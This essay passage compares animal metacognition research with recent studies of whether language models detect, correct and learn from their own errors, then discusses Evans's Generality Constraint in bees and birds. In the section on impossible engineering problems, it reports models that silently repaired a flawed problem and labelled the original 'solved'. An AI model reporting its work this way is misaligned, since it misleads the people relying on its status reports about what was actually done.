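Kornell, Son and Terrace withheld feedback until after the bet, so the monkeys could not have used that trial's outcome to decide how much to wager. They could still have used what they had learned on earlier trials, such as that slow answers often go unrewarded. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study* (2006), Smith, Redford and colleagues delayed the rewards for a series of trials and gave them out of order, which made it very hard to learn which stimuli to avoid. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement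 signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues gave monkeys and people a series of quite different tasks, and rearranged the feedback and withheld it until the end of each block of trials. This was meant to remove most of the cues that could otherwise explain why a monkey declined difficult trials in a new task.

These experiments make it unlikely that the monkeys had simply learned to avoid stimuli that lost them rewards, but they do not exclude the response-strength model. In that model, declining has the same strength for every stimulus, so the animal does not need to learn which stimuli are difficult, and it still declines stimuli in the middle of the range when feedback is scrambled. Crystal therefore argues that the model can also explain results with deferred feedback.

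Researchers still disagree about how well associative learning explains animals' behaviour in these tests. Smith, Shields and Washburn (2003), in *Inaugurating a new area of comparative cognition research*, reported a strong consensus among the commentators on their work that it could not explain what the animals did. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, accepted that it could explain some of the tests but thought it explained several important results poorly. Beran (2019) still held that some of the animals' behaviour went beyond associative learning and reactions to external cues, but granted that important challenges remained. Hampton (2019) was more confident than in an earlier review, and concluded that some of monkeys' metacognition appears to depend on introspection.

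Crystal replies that announcing a consensus will not settle the question. He wants supporters of animal metacognition to build explicit models of it, so that researchers can look for experiments where those models and the simpler ones predict different results. This is reasonable, because we cannot yet derive how often the monkey should decline from the claim that it "knows that it is unsure".

Even if their supporters are right, these experiments show only that some animals monitor their uncertainty, and perhaps that some register a likely error after choosing. Neither finding meets Allen's third condition. To test that condition, experimenters would have to give an animal no feedback and see whether its sorting improved, particularly on the kinds of item where it had bet low or withdrawn its answer. A pigeon following the learning rule could not improve in this way, because the rule needs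 an outcome from which to subtract the pigeon's expectation.

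## Whether language models detect their own misclassifications

Unlike a monkey, a language model can say that it is unsure, but it learned from a lot of text in which people express doubt, so its words may have little to do with how likely it is to be right. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore adapted the opt-out tests used with animals, which rely on the subject's choices rather than its reports.

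### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first takes a test alone. It then gets the same questions again as half of a two-member team, and can answer each one or pass it to its teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt begins with a record of 50 other questions that shows how often the teammate was right. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass mainly those.

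Six developers released the models between March 2024 and August 2025. Ackerman used 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual questions, many of them obscure, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

A model might pass on a question because it looks hard, which an onlooker could also judge. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's subject, length, proportion of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

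With these cues removed, Ackerman measured the correlation between getting a question right the first time and choosing to answer it in the game. Many models showed a real correlation, and newer ones tended to do better, but no model's correlation exceeded 0.3 on any set of questions. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation that the surface cues leave unexplained. Few models showed a correlation on all four sets.

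A single right or wrong answer is a crude measure of how sure a model was. Some developers release the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. The entropy of these probabilities is low when the model strongly favours one option and high when it spreads probability evenly across them. Low entropy correlated with choosing to answer, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best model.

The dolphin in Smith's experiment may have pressed the third paddle on hard trials only because neither of the other two responses was strong. A model could pass for the same reason if the answer letters compete with the letter for passing. Ackerman checked this with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained in the models tested. Hampton's macaques could similarly decline before the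 test pictures appeared, and both designs leave the same doubt. Reading a question may activate a possible answer strongly or weakly, and the model may decide based on that strength without representing itself as unsure.

Most models made poor use of whatever signal they had about their own errors. If a model and its teammate would each get half of 100 questions right, and the model passed to its teammate exactly the ones it would get wrong, the team would score about 75. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above that of its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly ever passed a question, even when the record showed that their teammate had always been right. Several were more likely to pass questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those.

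In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, the experimenter tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing the earlier answer. A model can do this reliably only if it can work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers after this message and after a neutral one saying that the answer had been "lost in transmission". The best models showed about half the change that perfect self-prediction would produce. Because the experimenter detects the error, the game does not test Allen's second condition, that an animal can detect some of its own errors.

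### Scoring finished work

Asking a model to assess work it has already done comes closer to that condition. In *AgentTime* (2026), models wrote programs and then estimated their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and predicted high scores even on tasks they had failed. In a second experiment, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several programs that scored below 50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, and predicted 86 per cent for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7 per cent.

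*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two ways to assess such estimates. Calibration is whether confidence matches the chance of being right, while sensitivity is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that marked all its programs ten points too low would be badly calibrated but could still rank them perfectly. Error detection needs sensitivity, so the lack of relation between Opus 4.8's estimates and its results is a more serious fault than Opus 5's underconfidence.

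The survey finds that models' sensitivity is generally weak to moderate, though some small studies found that models did better than people on particular tasks. It also reports a sceptical view that apparent metacognition in models is only a by-product of imitating patterns in their training text. Ackerman's results count somewhat against the simplest version of this view, because imitating human doubt would not obviously lead a model to pass on the questions that it finds hard itself, once the controls have accounted for how hard a question looks.

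### Keystone questions

A teacher can find out whether a student understands what a haiku is by asking a few questions, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will define haiku wrongly and make the same mistake when writing and sorting poems.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal argument about exams. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or a poem, as valid or invalid. One function, *f*\*, is correct. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is identical to *f*\*. A person who answers every keystone question correctly therefore understands the concept.

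The definition covers only human interpretations. Suppose a model defines haiku correctly but, when sorting poems, accepts any last line of five or six syllables. If no person has ever combined that definition with that mistake, teachers would have had no reason to write a question that exposes it, and the model would pass the exam with the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of the Russian story. An exam that works well for people is therefore a sound test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

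The researchers used definitions as their keystones. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept. For the concepts they had defined correctly, their failure rates were 0.55 in classifying and 0.40 in both generating and editing.

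The classification figure is a doubled error rate, while the other two are ordinary error rates. Guessing gives the wrong answer half the time, and the researchers doubled the rate so that 1 would mean chance. A figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples.

These gaps are still large, but judging them requires a human comparison, which the study lacks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing, but other items are less clear. The examples of psychological bias came from 40 posts in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct labels. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might easily disagree with an expert about whether the writer of a post is committing it.

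A definition may also be a poor keystone, since students can memorize one. When the keystone required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, it was only modestly better at predicting how the model would do on further examples.

All seven models are now old, so we can infer little about current models from their failure rates. The argument about keystones does not depend on those rates. A correct definition from a model is weaker evidence than the same definition from a person, because the model's training text contained many such definitions and we know much less about what mistakes models make.

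### Models as judges of their own examples

In the same paper, the original seven models and two others had to produce an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate query, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was an example of the concept. They again doubled the rate of disagreement so that a score of 1 would mean chance. The average score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so about 32 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

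The researchers call this incoherence. It is a reasonable measure of whether a model applies a concept consistently, but a poor measure of error detection. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme. This last step is what Allen's second condition requires, although the model needed a question to prompt it.

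A model can also be wrong to reject its own answer. In another of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. It answered that the two were third cousins, and then, as judge, rejected that answer. The answer was correct because the brothers' parents were great-great-grandparents of both people, and people who share great-great-grandparents are third cousins.

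Suppose two models each write 100 examples, of which 20 are bad, and then judge their own examples. The first rejects exactly those 20, so it detects all its errors but has a disagreement rate of 20 per cent. The second approves all 100, so it looks perfectly coherent but detects none of its errors. An experimenter has to know which examples were good to tell these cases apart.

A follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), gives some evidence that this is a real problem. It tested ten models on 491 concepts. GPT-4o was among them again, but most were newer, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Models usually accepted examples of a concept that they had written themselves, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.40 when they had to alter a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct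 and then answer it.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared these scores with how often each model repeated mistakes that physicians had identified in medical answers. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' general accuracy. The result comes from one clinical setting and only ten models, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as a sign that its answers are right.

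### One rule in five tasks

Poems and biases are familiar to any language model, so a failure to use them might be a failure to recall the right text. Beger and colleagues took the idea to ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Besides the usual task of producing a correct output grid, their test, PotARCin, has five more:

- **State the rule**, by writing a program that carries it out. The researchers run the program on several hundred grids.
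- **Recognise it**, by judging whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule. All five judgments must be right.
- **Produce an instance**, by making up a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Repair an instance**, by correcting a pair that breaks the rule, without changing it too much.
- **Invert the rule**, by finding a first grid that would lead to a given second one.

The results below, in per cent, are for the 400 public puzzles.

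| Model | Usual task | State | Recognise | Produce | Repair | Invert | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 74 | 84 | 77 | 84 | 85 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 79 | 76 | 88 | 86 | 88 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 67 | 72 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 72 | 80 | 86 | 39 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 57 | 42 | 65 | 69 | 77 | 21 |

The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its score on the usual task. Models passed all five tasks on only 1 to 8 per cent of the 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote.

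Much of this drop comes from requiring success on all five tasks at once. If GPT-5.4's successes on the five tasks were unrelated, it would pass all five on 0.74 × 0.84 × 0.77 × 0.84 × 0.85 of the puzzles, or about 34 per cent. It passed all five on 47 per cent, because a model that passes one task on a puzzle tends to pass the others. The models are also inconsistent between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets.

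Beger and colleagues tried to separate this unreliability from a failure to carry the rule across tasks. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when given each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2 per cent when given one task five times. So repeating one task exposes most of the failures, and varying the task exposes some more.

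The researchers also compared each model's program with its answers on other tasks. When the program was correct and the other answer was wrong, the two agreed 21 per cent of the time, or 17 per cent on the new puzzles. Beger and colleagues take this to show that models frequently contradict a rule they have stated correctly, but the low agreement is hardly surprising, because a correct rule and a wrong answer will nearly always conflict. Including the right answers as well is more informative. By the paper's counts, correct programs then conflict with about 8 per cent of the models' answers on the public puzzles and about 24 per cent on the new ones.

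Each task took place in a new conversation, where the model could not see its program and had to work out the rule again, so even these conflicts do not show a model contradicting a rule that it has in view. Some conflicts may come from inferring a different rule, and others from applying the rule incorrectly. PotARCin tests whether a model has a stable standard that it could check its work against. It is only indirectly about error detection, because none of the five tasks requires the model to check its own work.

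The most informative result concerns near misses, the wrong pairs in the recognition task that contained errors people had produced. On the new puzzles, some of these errors came from failed attempts to solve the puzzle, and the puzzle's author designed the rest. The models wrongly accepted 47 to 71 per cent of them, a much higher rate than for most kinds of program-generated error. People's errors often come from following a similar but incorrect rule, so they are a good test of whether a solver represents the right one. A few may also fit another rule that is consistent with the examples.

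Nobody gave people PotARCin's five extra tasks, so how well they would do is unknown. Most of the models ran with little reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6's score for passing all five tasks on the public puzzles fell from 38 to 22 per cent when it ran without extended reasoning, so more reasoning would probably raise the other models' scores.

### Correcting an answer without outside help

In most studies of whether models can fix their own mistakes, researchers ask a model to look at an answer again. They call this intrinsic self-correction if nobody tells the model whether the answer was right. *AhaPro* (2026) cites early work by Huang and colleagues, who found intrinsic self-correction unreliable and sometimes harmful because models changed right answers to wrong ones. It also cites Tyen and colleagues, who found that models did better when someone showed them where the error was.

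Counting only the mistakes a model fixes is misleading, because a model that changes its answers at random will fix some. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong for five models. One of their tests used logic puzzles in which the model must assign true or false to several statements so that a long formula holds. The formula might require "A or not B" and also "B or C". A proposed solution is easy to check even when finding one is hard. For example, if A is false and B is true, the first requirement fails. Another test used expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The figures are percentages of all the questions in each test.

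| Model | Logic: wrong to right | Logic: right to wrong | Expert: wrong to right | Expert: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

(The last row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro on the logic puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the expert questions.)

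The models clearly detected errors on the logic puzzles, where they fixed many wrong answers and almost never changed a right one to a wrong one. On the expert questions, all five models improved slightly overall but also abandoned many right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 11 per cent right, then abandoned more than three quarters of those answers. A model that could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would not do this, so Haiku seems to have been guessing again.

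This difference matters for Allen's argument that an animal that detects its errors must have an internal standard of comparison. In the logic puzzles, the standard is the formula in the prompt, so the model can check its answer against one requirement at a time. The expert questions provide no such standard, so the model has to rely on what it has learned. Most everyday classification, such as deciding whether something is a tree, is more like the expert questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) draws a similar contrast from other tests, and suggests that a model may detect a weak chain of reasoning but miss a false statement that reads well.

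Sometimes a model could correct an error but doesn't. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in one of two places, such as the statement that 1 + 1 = 3. Either the user had written it, or it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error from the user)

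A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its rate of right answers falls when the error is its own rather than a user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error and 28 per cent of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, or 65 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent for 14 open models, none of which had training in extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent.

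Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors, but "Wait" is also a strong hint that something is wrong, and such a hint would spoil a test on an animal. Tsui had also planted the errors, so the models had not made them. When models were shown their own mistakes as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

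Evidence conflicts on whether models are generally easier on their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checking answers to questions about medical images tended to favour their own answers over other models', and on average did so more strongly when their own were wrong. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports no clear bias of this kind in four models that revised text to meet instructions whose fulfilment anyone could check. Both results fit Stav and colleagues' finding that models were good at judging their own work when they had something explicit to check it against.

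### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested some newer, stronger models on a related ability, noticing errors in the problems they were given rather than in their own answers. Each of the 30 mechanics problems had a sound version and a version made impossible by changing one detail. In one impossible version, the loads on a beam must lift its left end by about 3.5 mm, but the problem states that a gauge shows the end moving down. The models were not told that anything might be wrong, and they had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

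Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. The older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, although it could solve most of the sound problems in a similar set. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only 3. On 14 of the 30, it ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but then drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 flawed problems. In all 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw. In 11, it quietly or openly repaired the problem, solved the repaired version, and marked the original "solved". A researcher who looked only at the status would have concluded that the models had missed the flaws.

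The wording of the answers offered to the models also affected the results. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for an explanation, three of the four models they retested rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three solved fewer of the sound ones. Researchers face the same difficulty when an animal can only peck a key or press a paddle, and they have no written reply to consult. An animal could register an error and still make the response that the experimenter counts as a failure to detect it.

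### Learning from the errors detected

Allen's third condition is that the animal gets better at discriminating because it has detected its errors. The birdwatcher who remembers the dark legs of a chiffchaff will look at the legs next time. When a language model corrects itself, the correction stays in the text of the conversation and can affect later replies there, but it usually does not change the connections in the network. The model may therefore make the same mistake in a new conversation, which does not include that text.

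Even within a conversation, models may make poor use of their earlier results. Liu and colleagues describe work by Cash and others, who found that models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done.

Lasting improvement in a language model comes from training, but it doesn't show that the model detects its own misclassifications. The pigeon that learned to expect less food from celery also improved through training, without having to detect that it had misclassified anything. When a model learns to predict text, the automatic procedure that adjusts the network computes each error, whether or not the model detects it.

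Training can make a model more inclined to correct itself. *AhaPro* mentions SCoRe, a method that does this with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Tsui found that in each collection of example replies used to train ordinary chat models, at least half the replies contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often mark a correction. Further training on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent. This is a lasting change in how often models correct themselves, but it does not show that a model which catches itself mistaking celery for a tree will make that mistake less often afterwards.

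Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when training improves its self-knowledge. They trained ten fairly small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that they would choose the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics excluded from training.

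On many of those topics, however, the trained models were mainly predicting something else. Yax and colleagues measured how consistently a model favours one option, whether or not it is the right one:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the model's answers ÷ the highest possible entropy)

With four options, the highest possible entropy is 2 bits. Suppose a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. The entropy is about 0.24 bits, so the model's consistency is 1 − 0.24/2 = 0.88, but its chance of being right is 0.01. If it judged its accuracy by its consistency, it would be very confident about a question it nearly always gets wrong.

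The trained models did make this mistake on questions unlike their training material. Their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy, and was far too high on many questions where they reliably chose the same wrong answer. On questions close to the training material, such as arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly. So the models had learned a general way to tell when they were wavering, which is what most opt-out tests on animals measure, but they could tell when they were wrong only on questions similar to those they had trained on. The training also relied on known answers and left the networks unable to answer the questions, so it could not have improved their classifications.

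Training in which the model's own verdicts supply the correction would match the third condition more closely. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes a basis for something similar. Different prompts make the same model act as a generator, which produces answers, or as a validator, which judges them. The two are consistent when the generator produces only answers that the validator accepts. Making them more consistent is meant to make the answers more accurate too. If accuracy improved with no outside information about which answers were right, especially on the kinds of question where the validator had rejected the generator's answers, the model would have learned from errors it had detected itself.

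The validator may be the part that is wrong. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match its own verdict on the two people at the family reunion would have taught it to stop calling them third cousins. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes. This does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does mean that greater consistency after such training would not be enough to show that the model had learned to classify better. The experimenter would still need independent answers to rule out that it had only learned to be consistent.

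## Recombining the elements of thought

An experimenter can run the first three tests on a single concept. A pigeon could sort trees, apply the category to new trees and notice its own mistakes without ever combining its representation of trees with anything else. But concepts are supposed to be parts of thoughts, and a thinker should be able to use the same part in different thoughts.

### The Generality Constraint

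The philosopher Gareth Evans gave this idea its best-known form in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) and called it the Generality Constraint. Evans held that someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is bald must also be able to think that John is bald and that Harry is happy. The four thoughts need only four concepts, two of people and two of properties.

Evans's reason was that thinking that John is happy draws on two separate abilities, thinking of John and knowing what it is for someone to be happy. A creature that could manage the original two thoughts but not the other two would give no sign of having these abilities separately. It might have one undivided state triggered by John's smile and another triggered by the sight of Harry's head. The constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can entertain, so the thinker need not believe that Harry is happy or have any evidence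 for it.

A thinker that meets the constraint can form many thoughts from a few concepts. For example, with 50 concepts, 20 of individuals and 30 of properties, it can entertain 20 × 30 = 600 simple thoughts.

Clapp and Duhau's *Varieties of the generality constraint* identifies three details that Evans left open and that affect how hard the constraint is to satisfy: what "able" means, what it takes to entertain a thought, and which new combinations count. Evans excluded combinations that mix categories, such as the thought that Caesar is a prime number, and conceded that human thinking might only approximate the ideal. Nearly anything satisfies the constraint if all three details are interpreted loosely, but people fail it if all three are interpreted strictly. Clapp and Duhau's example is "The health care bill passed Obama", which any English speaker can see is grammatical, although it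 is hard to say what would make it true.

Most of the argument about animals has been over how many combinations of concepts a creature must be able to think. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes strong and weak versions of the constraint. On the strong version, a creature that can think that *a* is *F* must be able to combine each of those concepts with every other suitable concept it could have. On the weak version, it must be able to combine each with only some others. An intermediate version, which requires many combinations, is vague but probably closest to what people do.

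### Honeybees on the way out and the way home

Peter Carruthers thinks that honeybees pass. A forager that finds nectar returns to the hive and dances on a vertical surface in the dark. The angle of the dance from the vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the waggles give its distance. In Carruthers, *On Being Simple Minded*, the argument turns on what a bee does with this information. On the way out, its reasoning would look something like this:

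- Belief: nectar is 200 metres north of the hive.
- Belief: I am at the hive.
- Desire: nectar.
- Action: fly 200 metres north.

On the way home it would be:

- Belief: nectar is 200 metres north of the hive.
- Belief: I am at the nectar.
- Desire: the hive.
- Action: fly 200 metres south.

The opening belief is the same in both cases, but it leads to opposite flights because the bee combines it with a different location and a different goal. The bee could not do this if the belief were just an instruction to fly north. (In a footnote, Carruthers adds that a single rule can cover both flights only if the bee first turns the belief round, into the belief that the hive is 200 metres south of the nectar.)

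One might object that the bee has no belief about nectar. The dance does not indicate what the food is, and the other bees find out by tasting what the dancer has brought back. Perhaps the taste just sets off a routine for flying wherever the dance points. Carruthers replies that foragers don't dance even for rich nectar if it is too far away, and that bees watching a dance ignore rich nectar if the distance is too great. So the bee must combine information about what the food is and how far away it is.

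This reply is weaker than it looks, because a mechanism can weigh two quantities without having structured beliefs. Carruthers makes this point about male crickets, which sing for mates or wait silently near a singer depending on their size and how many rivals are singing. He does not count this as acting on beliefs. The better evidence that bees have structured beliefs is that they use the same information for several purposes. If each task, such as scouting, returning or dancing, had its own separate system, the bee would need at least five systems that all repeated the same demanding calculations.

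Bees can also fly routes they have never flown before. Menzel and colleagues caught bees at a feeder, carried them in a dark box to an unfamiliar place and let them go. The bees flew the course they would have flown from the feeder, searched until they met a familiar landmark, and then headed straight home. The researchers thought the bees had either something like a map or a stock of landmarks, each with a remembered direction to the hive. A map would let a bee work out the relation between any two places on it, while remembered directions would let it relate each place only to the hive.

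Carruthers also cites a report that bees ignored dances that signaled food on a boat in the middle of a lake, as if they had checked the location against a mental map and found it implausible. That result is doubtful because Wray and colleagues found in 2008 that bees do not reject dances for such places.

Some thoughts never seem to occur to bees. A scout looking for a new home, for example, probably represents where each hollow tree is relative to the colony, but never that one tree is 200 metres north of another. Carruthers answers that never having a thought is different from being unable to have it. Our beliefs imply that mountains are harder to eat than rocks, but hardly anyone has thought so, because nobody needs to. The example shows that the two are different, but it doesn't show that bees can have the thoughts they seem to lack. Carruthers grants that bees may lack the means to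 work out where one tree is relative to another, but maintains that their beliefs could still have parts.

### Aguilera's reply

*Do honeybees have concepts?* (Aguilera Dreyse, 2011) traces the difficulty to another of Carruthers's own views, that an animal's mind is a set of specialised modules that share little information. Bees find their way outside the hive by the sun and landmarks. Inside, in the dark, they use gravity and smell. If two modules handle these tasks, each has its own way of representing the hive. A bee might then have to be outside to think that the hive is blue, and inside to think that it smells of wax.

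The bee's two representations are about the same hive, much as the Babylonians' concepts of the morning star and the evening star were about the same planet. The Babylonians could have discovered that the two stars were the same, but on this account the bee cannot combine its two representations. Aguilera Dreyse doubts that the bee has a concept of the hive in any useful sense.

The other part of the reply is about Evans's constraint, which requires a thinker to exercise the *same* ability in different thoughts. In Aguilera Dreyse's fictional example, one of a bee's modules recognises yellow flowers and another recognises a yellow hive. The bee can represent both the flower and the hive as yellow, which looks like recombination, but it uses a separate mechanism for each. A module with a few built-in combinations would satisfy Carruthers's weak version of the constraint, even though its parts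 could never be used outside the combinations that evolved.

Carruthers conceded that a bee might be able to think that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above the hive, but not that nectar is 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Clapp and Duhau point out that this is a failure only if the mixed thought is well formed. If the two modules use different systems of representation, the mixed thought belongs to neither, and the bee has not failed to think anything that either system allows. But this defence accepts Aguilera Dreyse's picture of a bee with two unconnected sets of representations. Each set may be perfectly general, as a chess player's notation is, without amounting to the kind of general thinking Evans had in mind.

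Neither side has direct evidence about whether a bee uses one representation of the hive or two. This problem doesn't arise for the flights out and home, because both take place outside the hive and presumably within one module. These flights are good evidence of recombination in a very small domain.

### Thinking about what is not there

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in 2009 that full conceptual thought requires more than the ability to recombine representations. It also requires stimulus-independence, the ability to use a representation when nothing present prompts it. Suppose a creature can represent any individual it knows as having any property it knows, but only when something in front of it indicates that this is so. It can think that John is bald when it sees his bald head, but it can never wonder whether he is bald or plan for the day when he will be. Camp calls such creatures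 "passive reactors".

The two requirements support each other. A creature that depends on present stimuli will form only the combinations it happens to meet, even if its system of representation allows many more. Being able to call up a representation at will is also of little use to a creature that can do so only as part of one fixed thought. Camp's best examples of animals that go beyond passive reaction involve reasoning about means to an end. An animal that looks for a tool must represent something that is not in front of it and that it wants only as a means to something else. Jake Quilty-Dunn, by contrast, denies that a concept has to be stimulus-independent.

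Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, divides each of Camp's two categories into two, giving four grades. Camp calls recombination that depends on present stimuli "causal-counterfactual".

| Grade | What the animal can represent | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow causal-counterfactual | Only what it now perceives to be so | Avocets and stilts defending nests |
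| Broad causal-counterfactual | Also distant, past or future things, when a present sign indicates them | Bees following a dance; hens hearing a food call |
| Lean spontaneous | Such things without any sign, if it has experienced them or represents them innately | Chimpanzees carrying tools to a termite nest |
| Robust spontaneous | Things it has never experienced | Crows and rooks bending wire into hooks |

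The nest defenders are two shorebirds, American avocets and black-necked stilts. In field studies by Sordahl, birds with eggs were more aggressive towards gulls, which eat eggs, while birds with chicks were more aggressive towards herons, which eat chicks. Birds that had lost their broods did not react to predators. Danón suggests that the birds represent kinds of predator and attribute different dangers to them. But they might equally have a separate response for each pairing of predator and brood, since there are only four, and the observations don't rule this out.

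Hens are a better example of animals responding to something out of sight. A cockerel calls when he finds food and calls faster for better food. Hens approach a calling cockerel more readily than a silent one, and more readily still when the calls indicate a food they prefer, even if they cannot see the food. So the call gives them information about the presence and quality of food. It is less clear whether they combine two representations, because they could simply find faster calls more attractive.

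Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of the Congo, arrive at underground termite nests already carrying their tools. They puncture the ground with a stout stick, then push a thinner one down the hole to fish for termites. They can't see the nest when they pick up the sticks, and no particular cue seems to prompt them. Danón calls this recombination lean because they have fished for termites many times before.

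In a similar test, great apes watched an experimenter hide a grape and a frozen juice, which they preferred. They chose the juice after five minutes but the grape after an hour, when the juice would have melted. Danón takes this to show that apes can recall what was hidden, where and how long ago without any present cue. However, the apes were standing in front of the hiding places when they chose, and these might have served as cues. The apes might also have learned to choose the grape whenever their memory of the hiding was faint.

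Robust recombination is the hardest grade to demonstrate, because an experimenter has to know what the animal has experienced. Danón's main example is a New Caledonian crow called Betty. In 2002 Weir and colleagues gave Betty and a male crow a hooked wire, a straight wire, and a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away. Betty tried the straight wire several times, then bent it into a hook and lifted out the bucket. She did the same on most later trials when she had only straight wire. She had never bent wire before the experiment or seen anyone do it.

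Betty's wire hook looked like a new idea, but the evidence for that has weakened. Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild-caught crows of Betty's species often bend the hooked tools they make from twigs. Betty may have applied a habit of her species to an unusual material, which would still be transfer, but of a more ordinary kind. The rooks that Bird and Emery tested in 2009 are now better evidence, because rooks don't use tools in the wild. All four bent straight wire into a hook and got the food. Goffin's cockatoos, which are not known to bend materials in the wild either, did less well. Three of 13 made a working hook, only one of them without training on the steps, and none on the first trial.

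### Quantities that will not combine

Some representations may fail to recombine even within a single domain. Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, argues that this happens in cognition as well as perception, and that these states are not conceptual. Beck's central case is approximate number. Many animals can tell which of two groups is larger without counting, by using analogue magnitudes, which represent a quantity somewhat as the height of mercury in a thermometer represents temperature.

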